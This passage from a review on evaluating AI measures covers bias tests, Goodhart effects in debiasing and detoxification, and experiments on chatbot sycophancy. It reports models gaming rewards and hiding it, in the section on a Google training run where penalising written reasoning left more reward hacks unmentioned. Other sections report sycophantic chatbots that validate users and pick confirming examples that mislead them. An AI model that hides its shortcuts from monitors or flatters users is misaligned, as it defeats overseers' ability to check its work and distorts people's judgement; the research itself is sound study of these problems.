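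### Short tests and realistic writing tasks

Most people use language models to write things, and unequal treatment is harder to define for a story than for a job. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether common bias tests predict stereotypes in longer texts. They call the common tests "trick tests" because they are contrived to draw out biased answers, and they call the tests on longer texts RUTEd evaluations, for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects.

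The short tests used WinoBias sentences and measured the probability that a male or female word follows a phrase such as "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, a profile of an imaginary user for product designers, and a reading exercise for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and the researchers counted pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

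They used three measures, where *p* is the share or probability of the outcome named in the subscript:

*neutrality = average of |p_male − p_female|*

*skew = average of (p_male − p_female)*

*stereotype = average of (p_stereotypical − p_anti-stereotypical)*

If a model made every nurse a woman and every plumber a man, it would score 1 on neutrality (the worst value), 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. If it reversed the genders, only the stereotype score would change, to −1. A report that a model "has no gender skew" can therefore be true even if the model's stories completely segregate jobs by gender.

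Of the three sizes of Llama 2 in the study, the middle one was the least biased on all the short tests. In realistic use, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, which covered three measures on each of three writing tasks. Picking one of the three models at random for each comparison would find the least biased one three times on average. The four PaLM models showed a similar pattern. In the published version, Lum and colleagues (2025) report no significant correlation between the standard measures and those for longer texts.

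Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The more useful finding may be that results also differed among the three realistic tasks, even though all three used the same measures and occupations. A company that sells a storytelling app would therefore learn little from a test of user profiles, and the makers of a general chatbot would need to test many tasks. Lum and colleagues also wrote the prompts themselves, so even these tests may not match what real users would type.

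### Word associations and simulated decisions

The Implicit Association Test, the test for people that inspired WEAT, has also led to a new test for chatbots. In the original test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. If someone sorts faster when "woman" shares a key with "family" than with "career", psychologists infer that the person associates women with family.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for models whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of them next to each word in a list. The bias score is

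*bias = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1*

If a model divides seven family words and seven work words between Julia and Ben, and gives Julia five family words and two work words and Ben the rest, it scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A model that follows the stereotype completely, giving Julia every family word and Ben every work word, scores 1.

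In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided, for example, which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The eight models included GPT-4, which had seemed almost unbiased on existing benchmarks such as BBQ, where it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of the ambiguous questions. On the new tests, the models showed stereotypical associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes and made biased choices for 19 of 21. GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones.

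These results show that a good BBQ score doesn't guarantee equal treatment in other tasks. Models with more parameters tended to have stronger associations in the word test, but the bias in their choices was unrelated to size, so the two tests don't rank the eight models in the same order.

The direct evidence comes only from GPT-4. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Bai and colleagues put both tests in one prompt and compared each choice with the word associations GPT-4 had just made. The odds of a discriminatory choice were 2.68 times as high when the association score was 1 point higher (95 percent interval, 2.1 to 3.4). If GPT-4 made a discriminatory choice half the time after balanced associations, it would make one 73 percent of the time after fully stereotyped ones.

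That is a substantial relationship, but the study's design makes it hard to interpret. The model's own word list was in its context when it made the choice, so the list may have influenced the choice. The researchers also wrote the choices to match the associations. The link may be weaker or absent when a company gives a model résumés without first giving it a word test.

GPT-4's answers were also less biased when it judged one person at a time and answered yes or no. It said yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100 percent of the time when asked whether they should study humanities. Ranking applicants for a single job resembles the comparative test, while deciding whether each applicant meets a minimum standard is closer to the yes-or-no test, so a bias score from one test may not apply to the other kind of decision.

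Psychologists have argued for years about whether the Implicit Association Test predicts people's behaviour, and Bai and colleagues describe the findings as mixed. They quote a 2019 meta-analysis in which Kurdi and colleagues found so much variation between studies that they recommended asking when implicit measures predict behaviour rather than whether they do. Evidence this disputed can't support the validity of WEAT or the chatbot test. Even if the Implicit Association Test were shown to predict behaviour, that wouldn't validate the other two, because neither measures a person's reaction time.

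Bai and colleagues treat their word test as a first indicator of problems. They don't necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The test is useful for prompting further investigation, but it can only find stereotypes that its designers already know. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can also develop new biases, which a list of familiar stereotypes would not include.

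### From a simulated selection to a lost job

These studies measured misread pronouns, missed hate speech, stories generated for children but never read to them, and résumé screening for fictional jobs. No employer turned anyone away. The résumé simulation comes closest to measuring harm, because its results can be converted into a number of people affected.

Suppose 1,000 vacancies each attract eight equally qualified applicants, one from each group in the study. If names made no difference, Black women would get about 125 of the jobs. If a model's rankings give them 85, they lose 40 jobs. The total number of rejections is 7,000 either way, so neither counting rejections nor surveying disappointed applicants would reveal the harm.

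The estimate of 40 lost jobs assumes that employers follow the ranking. If they follow it for half of the vacancies and choose without bias for the rest, the loss is 20 jobs. The loss could be more than 40 if recruiters share the model's bias and act on it more freely when the software's ranking seems to support it. Cyberey and colleagues cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions and increased racial disparities.

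How much a rejection harms an applicant also depends on other employers. An applicant who applies for ten jobs, with a 20 percent chance of getting each one, has an 89 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. If all ten employers use the same model and it ranks her the same way every time, her chance could be as low as 20 percent. The selection gap at each employer could be the same in both cases, so even a perfect simulation of one company's hiring wouldn't show how many people end up without work.

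The models in the selection and decision studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may treat applicants more equally or less equally. For any model that ranks people, however capable, average scores may not show how unequal selection is when places are scarce. A developer claiming that a new model makes hiring fairer should therefore report who gets selected for a realistic number of places, and ask employers how they use the ranking.

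## Experiments that change a model to improve its score

Comparing different models can't show whether lowering a model's bias score will make it treat people more equally. Van der Wal and colleagues propose testing a bias measure more directly by removing the parts of a model that the measure identifies as biased, then checking whether the model does less harm. If those parts cause the harm, it should fall along with the score. A valid measure should also give a worse score to a model that someone has deliberately made more biased.

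The test needs an outcome to check, and Van der Wal and colleagues prefer one close to real life, such as who gets a job. They acknowledge that the link between such an outcome and the model's bias is harder to assess. Most researchers have settled for outcomes closer to the model's output, such as people's ratings of what it writes.

### Three reasons a better score can mislead

Suppose a company measures flattery by counting how often its chatbot calls a user's work "brilliant", and trains the model until it stops using the word. If use of the word was never closely related to unwarranted praise, the score was a poor measure from the start. If the word was a good sign of flattery but the chatbot now writes "remarkable" instead, the training has spoiled the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. If flattery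 did fall but the chatbot also stopped telling writers what they had done well, the training had a side effect.

Researchers can tell a poor measure, a spoiled measure and a side effect apart by comparing the score with an independent measure of flattery before and after training. A poor measure is unrelated to flattery even before training, while a spoiled one tracks flattery before training but not afterwards. With a side effect, the score and flattery fall together, and researchers find the damage only if they think to measure whatever else the training harmed.

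### Word embeddings without a gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two methods of removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods relied on the same definition of a word's bias:

*bias(w) = w · (he − she)*

Here each word stands for its list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A positive value means the word is closer to "he" than to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues had adjusted finished embeddings to make this value zero for all words except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues had trained new embeddings that pushed most gender information into the last number of each list, which users could drop.

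A simplified example shows what such methods can miss. Suppose each word has two numbers, and the first measures how close it is to "she" (negative) or "he" (positive). "Nurse" is (−0.3, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.9) and "captain" is (0.4, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero gives all three words a bias score of zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

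Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in real embeddings. They had a program sort the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without telling it the words' gender associations. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time on either task.

| Check | Adjusted embeddings, before → after | Retrained embeddings, ordinary → debiased |
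|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender association | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender association | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation of original bias with bias of neighbouring words | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |

Goodhart's law fits this case. Before debiasing, a word's score was a good predictor of its neighbouring words. Debiasing made the score uninformative but left the neighbours largely the same. Gonen and Goldberg warn that résumé-sorting software could still learn to favour men from the remaining pattern, though they tested only words.

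The later tests by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues support the warning, since lower bias scores didn't reliably lead to fairer applications. Similarly, GPT-4 made stereotyped choices despite a good BBQ score, but Bai and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after debiasing, so BBQ may have been a poor measure of those choices from the start.

### Detoxified language models

Training against a toxicity score has had better results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) took a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and trained other versions on web text, after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22 percent of the documents. They also filtered the output by having the model write up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier accepted one. The table shows how often at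 least one of 25 continuations of the same opening got a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |

People then rated 300 samples from each version, with at least three raters per sample. Their average toxicity ratings generally fell as Perspective's scores fell. Improving the score therefore also improved an independent outcome, although a rater's judgement of a text is only an indirect measure of harm to a reader.

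After strong detoxification, however, most of the samples that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2 percent of the samples scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

After training, a larger share of a classifier's flags can be false even if its error rates haven't changed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 80 percent of the toxic replies and 2 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 98 flags, of which 18 are false. If training cuts the toxic replies to 10, the same classifier raises about 28 flags, of which 20 are false. Flags fall by 71 percent, which understates the 90 percent fall in toxic replies. But a developer who tries to get rid of the last 28 flags will mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues similarly doubt that reducing very low scores further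 would make text less toxic to human readers.

The filtering also had side effects. The model with the strictest training filter predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English.

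Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem with GPT-2 and four detoxification methods. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English. A second method, used at high strength, raised that ratio to almost 400.

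Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 tweets and judged those from all four detoxification methods less toxic than those from plain GPT-2. But the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the tweet was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the training labels, because annotators often mistake the dialect for abuse and real abuse often mentions minorities. The classifiers therefore already measured toxicity poorly in these texts, and detoxification carried their errors into the models' output. Speakers of the dialect may have to write differently to get a useful answer, which would be a quality-of-service harm, though the experiment didn't follow any users.

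Checks for side effects can also miss them. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts any text with a probability of at least *ε*, a model's loss (its average prediction error per token, or word piece) on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most

*−ln(ε) / n*

A filter could make a model produce 100-token passages about actresses a hundred times less often while raising its loss on them by no more than 0.046 per token. A small change in loss is therefore weak evidence that a filter hasn't harmed a group.

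These models were small and much less capable than current chatbots, so the side effects may differ in size in current systems. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers kept using Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models, so the underlying problem persisted.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In a more recent case, a penalty meant to discourage a behaviour taught a model to hide it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to spot "reward hacking", which means earning a good grade by a shortcut, such as changing a test instead of fixing the program it checks. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related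 to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
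| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was hacking more, but a developer who counted mentions would have seen a modest improvement, and one who searched for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement.

Goodhart's law fits this case best, because the reasoning revealed 89 percent of hacks at the start and only 64 percent at the end. In a comparable run that Google examined without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since a model can learn new shortcuts whenever they earn reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

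### Training for warmth

A score can also remain a good measure of its attribute while something else gets worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real chatbot conversations, had them rewritten to be warmer in a way meant to keep the same content, and trained five models on them. Scores on a warmth metric rose, and human raters agreed that the new replies were warmer.

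The warm models also made more mistakes. Their error rate on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for each of the four tests was below 9.)

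To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with cold, concise replies. Error rates fell by as much as 13 points or rose by as much as 3, depending on the model and test. The extra errors therefore probably came from training for warmth, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

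Standard tests would have missed most of this. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, and warm models refused harmful requests about as often. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into harmful replies. The two studies may differ because a model can refuse a plain request and still comply with a disguised one. Cheung and Yang suspect that the training data, rather than warmth itself, may be the cause. Their alternative data pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so a model can learn to be kind to someone without agreeing with them.

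### Reducing one kind of sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to target because the word covers several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each behaviour, they took the average activations when it was present and subtracted the average when it was absent. Adding or removing the resulting pattern made that behaviour stronger or weaker without affecting the other two, across several families of models.

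A developer could therefore reduce a model's agreement with false claims without reducing its flattery. The result is also encouraging, because it suggests that a model can agree less with false claims without rejecting users who are right. But ordinary training is less precise than this kind of steering and may change several behaviours at once.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) identified the roughly 3 percent of neurons in part of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, that best predicted sycophancy, and retrained only those. They compared this with an earlier method that retrains a model on synthetic examples in which the truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy in every row.

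| Test | Untrained | Selected neurons | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about language research | 91% | 50% | 49% |
| Questions about philosophy | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Questions about politics | 50% | 80% | 49% |
| Syco-bench, moving towards the user's opinion | 4.39 | 2.68 | −0.36 |
| Syco-bench, playing along with delusions | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.52 |

A company that reported only the first two rows could say that retraining selected neurons had nearly halved sycophancy, even though the same model sided with users more often on politics and played along with delusions slightly more. Those two rows are also ambiguous, because a model that chose at random between each question's two answers, one sycophantic and one neutral, would score 50 percent too.

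OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 raises a similar problem. When OpenAI launched the model in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which compares chatbots' replies to requests for advice with people's replies. Celebi and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave in to users' wrong answers far less often than GPT-4, so OpenAI may have reduced that behaviour without doing much about excessive validation. If so, how often a model gives in was never a good measure of sycophancy in general, and Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain the difference between the two results. But GPT-5's high ELEPHANT score alone doesn't show that training failed to reduce excessive validation, because its predecessor may have scored even higher.

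To support such a claim, a developer should run the old and new models on the same tests, including some not used in training. People should also judge a random sample of each model's replies, including replies with good scores. If training has taught a model to avoid the signs that a score detects, the remaining failures will be among those replies.

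## Experiments on people exposed to the scored behaviour

Judges who read a sample of a model's replies can tell whether the replies have improved, but not how they affected users. To measure those effects, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in one behaviour, then compare the groups. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a flattering chatbot may already differ from those who don't. These experiments give evidence about two terms in the earlier sum over situations, the chance *a* that someone acts on a reply and the chance *h* that acting on it hurts them. Most of the experiments concern sycophancy.

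### Approving and condemning chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. Cheng, Lee and colleagues released two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, under the same title in 2025. Cheng also led the work on ELEPHANT.

The team first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. Models endorsed 51 percent of the writers whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 47 percent of statements about problematic actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 51, 47 and 48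 percentage points. A relative increase of 49 percent would mean that models endorsed about 58 percent of advice seekers, but they endorsed about 87 percent.

Even the 87 percent rate overstates how often users meet this behaviour, because it leaves out replies that took no explicit stance. A typical model took a stance on only 885 of 3,027 requests for advice, so it explicitly endorsed the user in roughly 25 percent of all its replies.

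In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o disagreed. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version rewritten to take the forum's side. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the effect of the approving version compared with the condemning one, on 7-point scales except for trust, which runs from 0 to 7.

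| Outcome | Vignettes, 804 people | Vignettes, 801 people | Live chat, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives in live chats, but both 95 percent intervals excluded zero. They were 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair. Willingness to repair is the average response to three statements, that the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. It fell by 0.49, or about 10 percent, which implies a drop from roughly 4.9 to 4.4. The average participant therefore still leaned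 towards making amends.

Participants in the vignette experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the story. Seventy-five percent of those who had read a condemning reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating is, although nobody received the messages.

In one vignette experiment, the researchers wrote each reply in both a warm and a machine-like style. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person, but approval swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. If a company's sycophancy score fell because its chatbot had become less warm,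 the company would have no reason to expect better judgement from its users.

The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence of harm. First, they had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could come from approval, condemnation or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Second, approval is sycophantic only if it is unwarranted, and in the live chats nobody had established who was in the wrong. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for, and the condemning chatbot may have persuaded some people who were not at fault to apologise.

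### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. A second pass through the model removed any remaining affirmation from its replies. The five studies had 3,075 participants in total, and those that involved a chatbot used versions of GPT-4o.

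The longest study assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics chosen because uncritical approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, given here without its sign.

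| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | Weaker by 0.37 points | 0.19 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |
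| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 |

A *d* of 0.20 is small. If satisfaction is roughly normally distributed, a random user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the sycophantic one 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance, and only the preference between advisers clearly changed. They registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating more than the others do.

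It is still among the most direct evidence that sycophancy harms ordinary users, because being less satisfied with one's friends and family is itself an unwelcome experience. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction partly by narrowing the gap between how well users felt understood by people and by the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. Statistically, this narrowing accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction, but the analysis can't prove the cause because the researchers didn't assign the gap at random. A separate experiment with 592 people fits the explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18), and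 felt less need to discuss the matter further (*d* = 0.26).

The comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether either group was less satisfied than it would have been without a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot also didn't worsen people's mood compared with the other two.

When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Most of them said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that made its chatbot less sycophantic might therefore lose users to a rival, and some of the harm would then move to the rival's chatbot.

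### Blame and the missing neutral chatbot

In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested a simpler possible explanation for the lower satisfaction, that complaining about a friend to an agreeable chatbot makes people think worse of the friend. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no less inclined to consider the other person's perspective.

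This appears to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants felt more in the right after a single approving conversation. The study of 1,099 people was probably large enough to detect effects of the size Cheng found. If its participants were split evenly between two chatbots, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.17 standard deviations. Judging by the published intervals, the effects in Cheng's live chats were about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair.

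The outcomes differ, since someone can feel justified without blaming the other person any more than before. The comparisons also differ, and another result from the three-week study suggests that this matters more. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging chatbot, but not clearly more certain than users of the neutral one. Much of Cheng's effect may therefore come from the chatbot that condemned people. If the approving chatbot leaves users at 5.2 on the scale of feeling in the right, the condemning one leaves them at 4.1, and a neutral one would have left them at 5.0 (an invented figure), then approval explains only 0.2 of the 1.1-point gap.

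If a developer trains a model to give neutral replies instead of approval, its sycophancy score will improve, but users may remain almost as sure of themselves as before. To get the effect in Cheng's experiments, the chatbot may have to tell people when they are wrong. An experiment could test this by comparing approving, neutral and condemning chatbots, using Cheng's questions about apology.

### Flattery and one-sided facts

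*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were, before the researchers assigned them to a chatbot. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased.

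The team also separated the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's validation from those of its one-sided presentation of facts. The one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while the validation made them enjoy the conversation more. A benchmark that counts validating language would therefore miss the one-sided facts that change attitudes. A developer could train a chatbot to stop praising its users and report a much better score, while the users' opinions kept moving towards the extremes as fast as before.

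A more extreme opinion may not be a harm, since an extreme view can be correct. The experiments also lasted only minutes, so they don't show whether the change in opinion persisted. Bo and colleagues (2025) used tasks with a right answer, which avoids the first problem. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, the study showed that sycophantic models impair people's performance and learning.

### Correct examples that mislead

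Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how one-sided evidence can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how far a new piece of evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses:

*new odds = old odds × Pr(evidence | hypothesis 1) / Pr(evidence | hypothesis 2)*

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tries to guess the rule behind them. She thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and considers this four times as likely as the true rule, "any three even numbers". She tells a chatbot her guess, and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If her rule allows 10 sequences and the true rule allows 100 (invented figures), that example has a probability of 1/10 under her rule and 1/100 under the true one. Her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, so her confidence goes from 80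 to 98 percent.

Her arithmetic is right, but she wrongly assumed that the chatbot picked the example at random from everything the true rule allows. It picked an example to fit her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the example is no evidence and the odds should have stayed at 4 to 1. A random sequence of even numbers would have broken her rule 90 percent of the time, and she would have seen her mistake.

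Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, then guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They guessed and rated their confidence again after each of two further examples from the chatbot. The table shows how many participants found the rule and how confidence changed from the first guess to the last.

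| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary model did about as badly at finding the rule as people using one instructed to confirm their guesses. This is valuable evidence because nobody had told the ordinary model to be sycophantic. Another version was instructed to praise people's thinking but not told how to choose examples, and 11.8 percent of the people using it found the rule. That fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that validation isn't what changes beliefs, though so few people found the rule that chance could have had a large effect on the result.

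The gap between examples that fit the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.143), but the gap between random examples and the ordinary model is very unlikely to be (95 percent interval 13 to 34 percentage points). People in the random group dropped out more often, and 16 percent of them never gave a final confidence rating. Even if all the missing people had failed, about 25 percent of the group would have found the rule, roughly four times the rate for the ordinary model.

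The experiment also shows a limit of honesty scores. The examples that misled people all obeyed the true rule, so a test for false statements would not flag them. MASK would not flag them either, because the chatbot never contradicted itself. The harm came from the examples that the chatbot left out, though it was only a wrong guess in a five-minute game. Batista and Griffiths don't know whether the effect would be weaker for deeply held beliefs, which are harder to shift, or stronger, because models may take more care not to offend.

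### Whether people act on bad advice

A false or one-sided answer can usually hurt someone only if they rely on it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, summarises two relevant experiments. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that, after 20-minute conversations with a chatbot, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Landes and colleagues (2026) varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice.

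The results suggest that people follow chatbots readily, though not uncritically. They also support the assumption, made in the earlier example of two invented models, that the same error can do more harm coming from a more persuasive model. Neither experiment measured how often people followed factually wrong advice, so neither provides a value of *a* for a harm estimate.

Sycophancy may increase *a* directly. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral or challenging chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user. The two effects would multiply, because a larger share of people would intend to follow worse advice.

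### Hiding toxic posts

In the field experiment mentioned earlier, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media, which is evidence against the idea that toxicity generally drives people away. The design is stronger than a laboratory study because people were using the platforms for their own reasons. But time spent is a poor measure of harm, because someone may stay longer when an insult has made them angry enough to reply, even though they may be better off closing the page. The same is true for sycophancy, since the approving chatbot in Cheng's experiments made people more willing to return but less willing to repair a conflict. A company that used engagement to check whether its toxicity or sycophancy score reflected harm could get the answer backwards.

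The posts also came from people rather than chatbots. A stranger's insult on a public page has an audience and may start a quarrel, while a chatbot's insult usually reaches one person, who can close the window. The experiment is therefore a better test of the theory behind the toxicity score than of how a toxic chatbot would affect its users.

### Four weeks of voice and text

Random assignment can also show that an apparent harm has another cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the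 chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

In the trial, people who used chatbots more were lonelier. Because nobody assigned the amount of use at random, this could mean either that chatbots make people lonely or that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

The researchers didn't vary sycophancy, so the trial's null result is weak evidence about its effects. The result also doesn't rule out small effects of voice. With about 327 people for each mode of use, the trial had a little over a 70 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, the size of the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

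### Graded doses of friendliness

Most of these experiments compare two or three versions of a chatbot, so they show little about how effects change with the strength of a behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested five versions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They made the versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the activations of a Llama model, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 as the unaltered model. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

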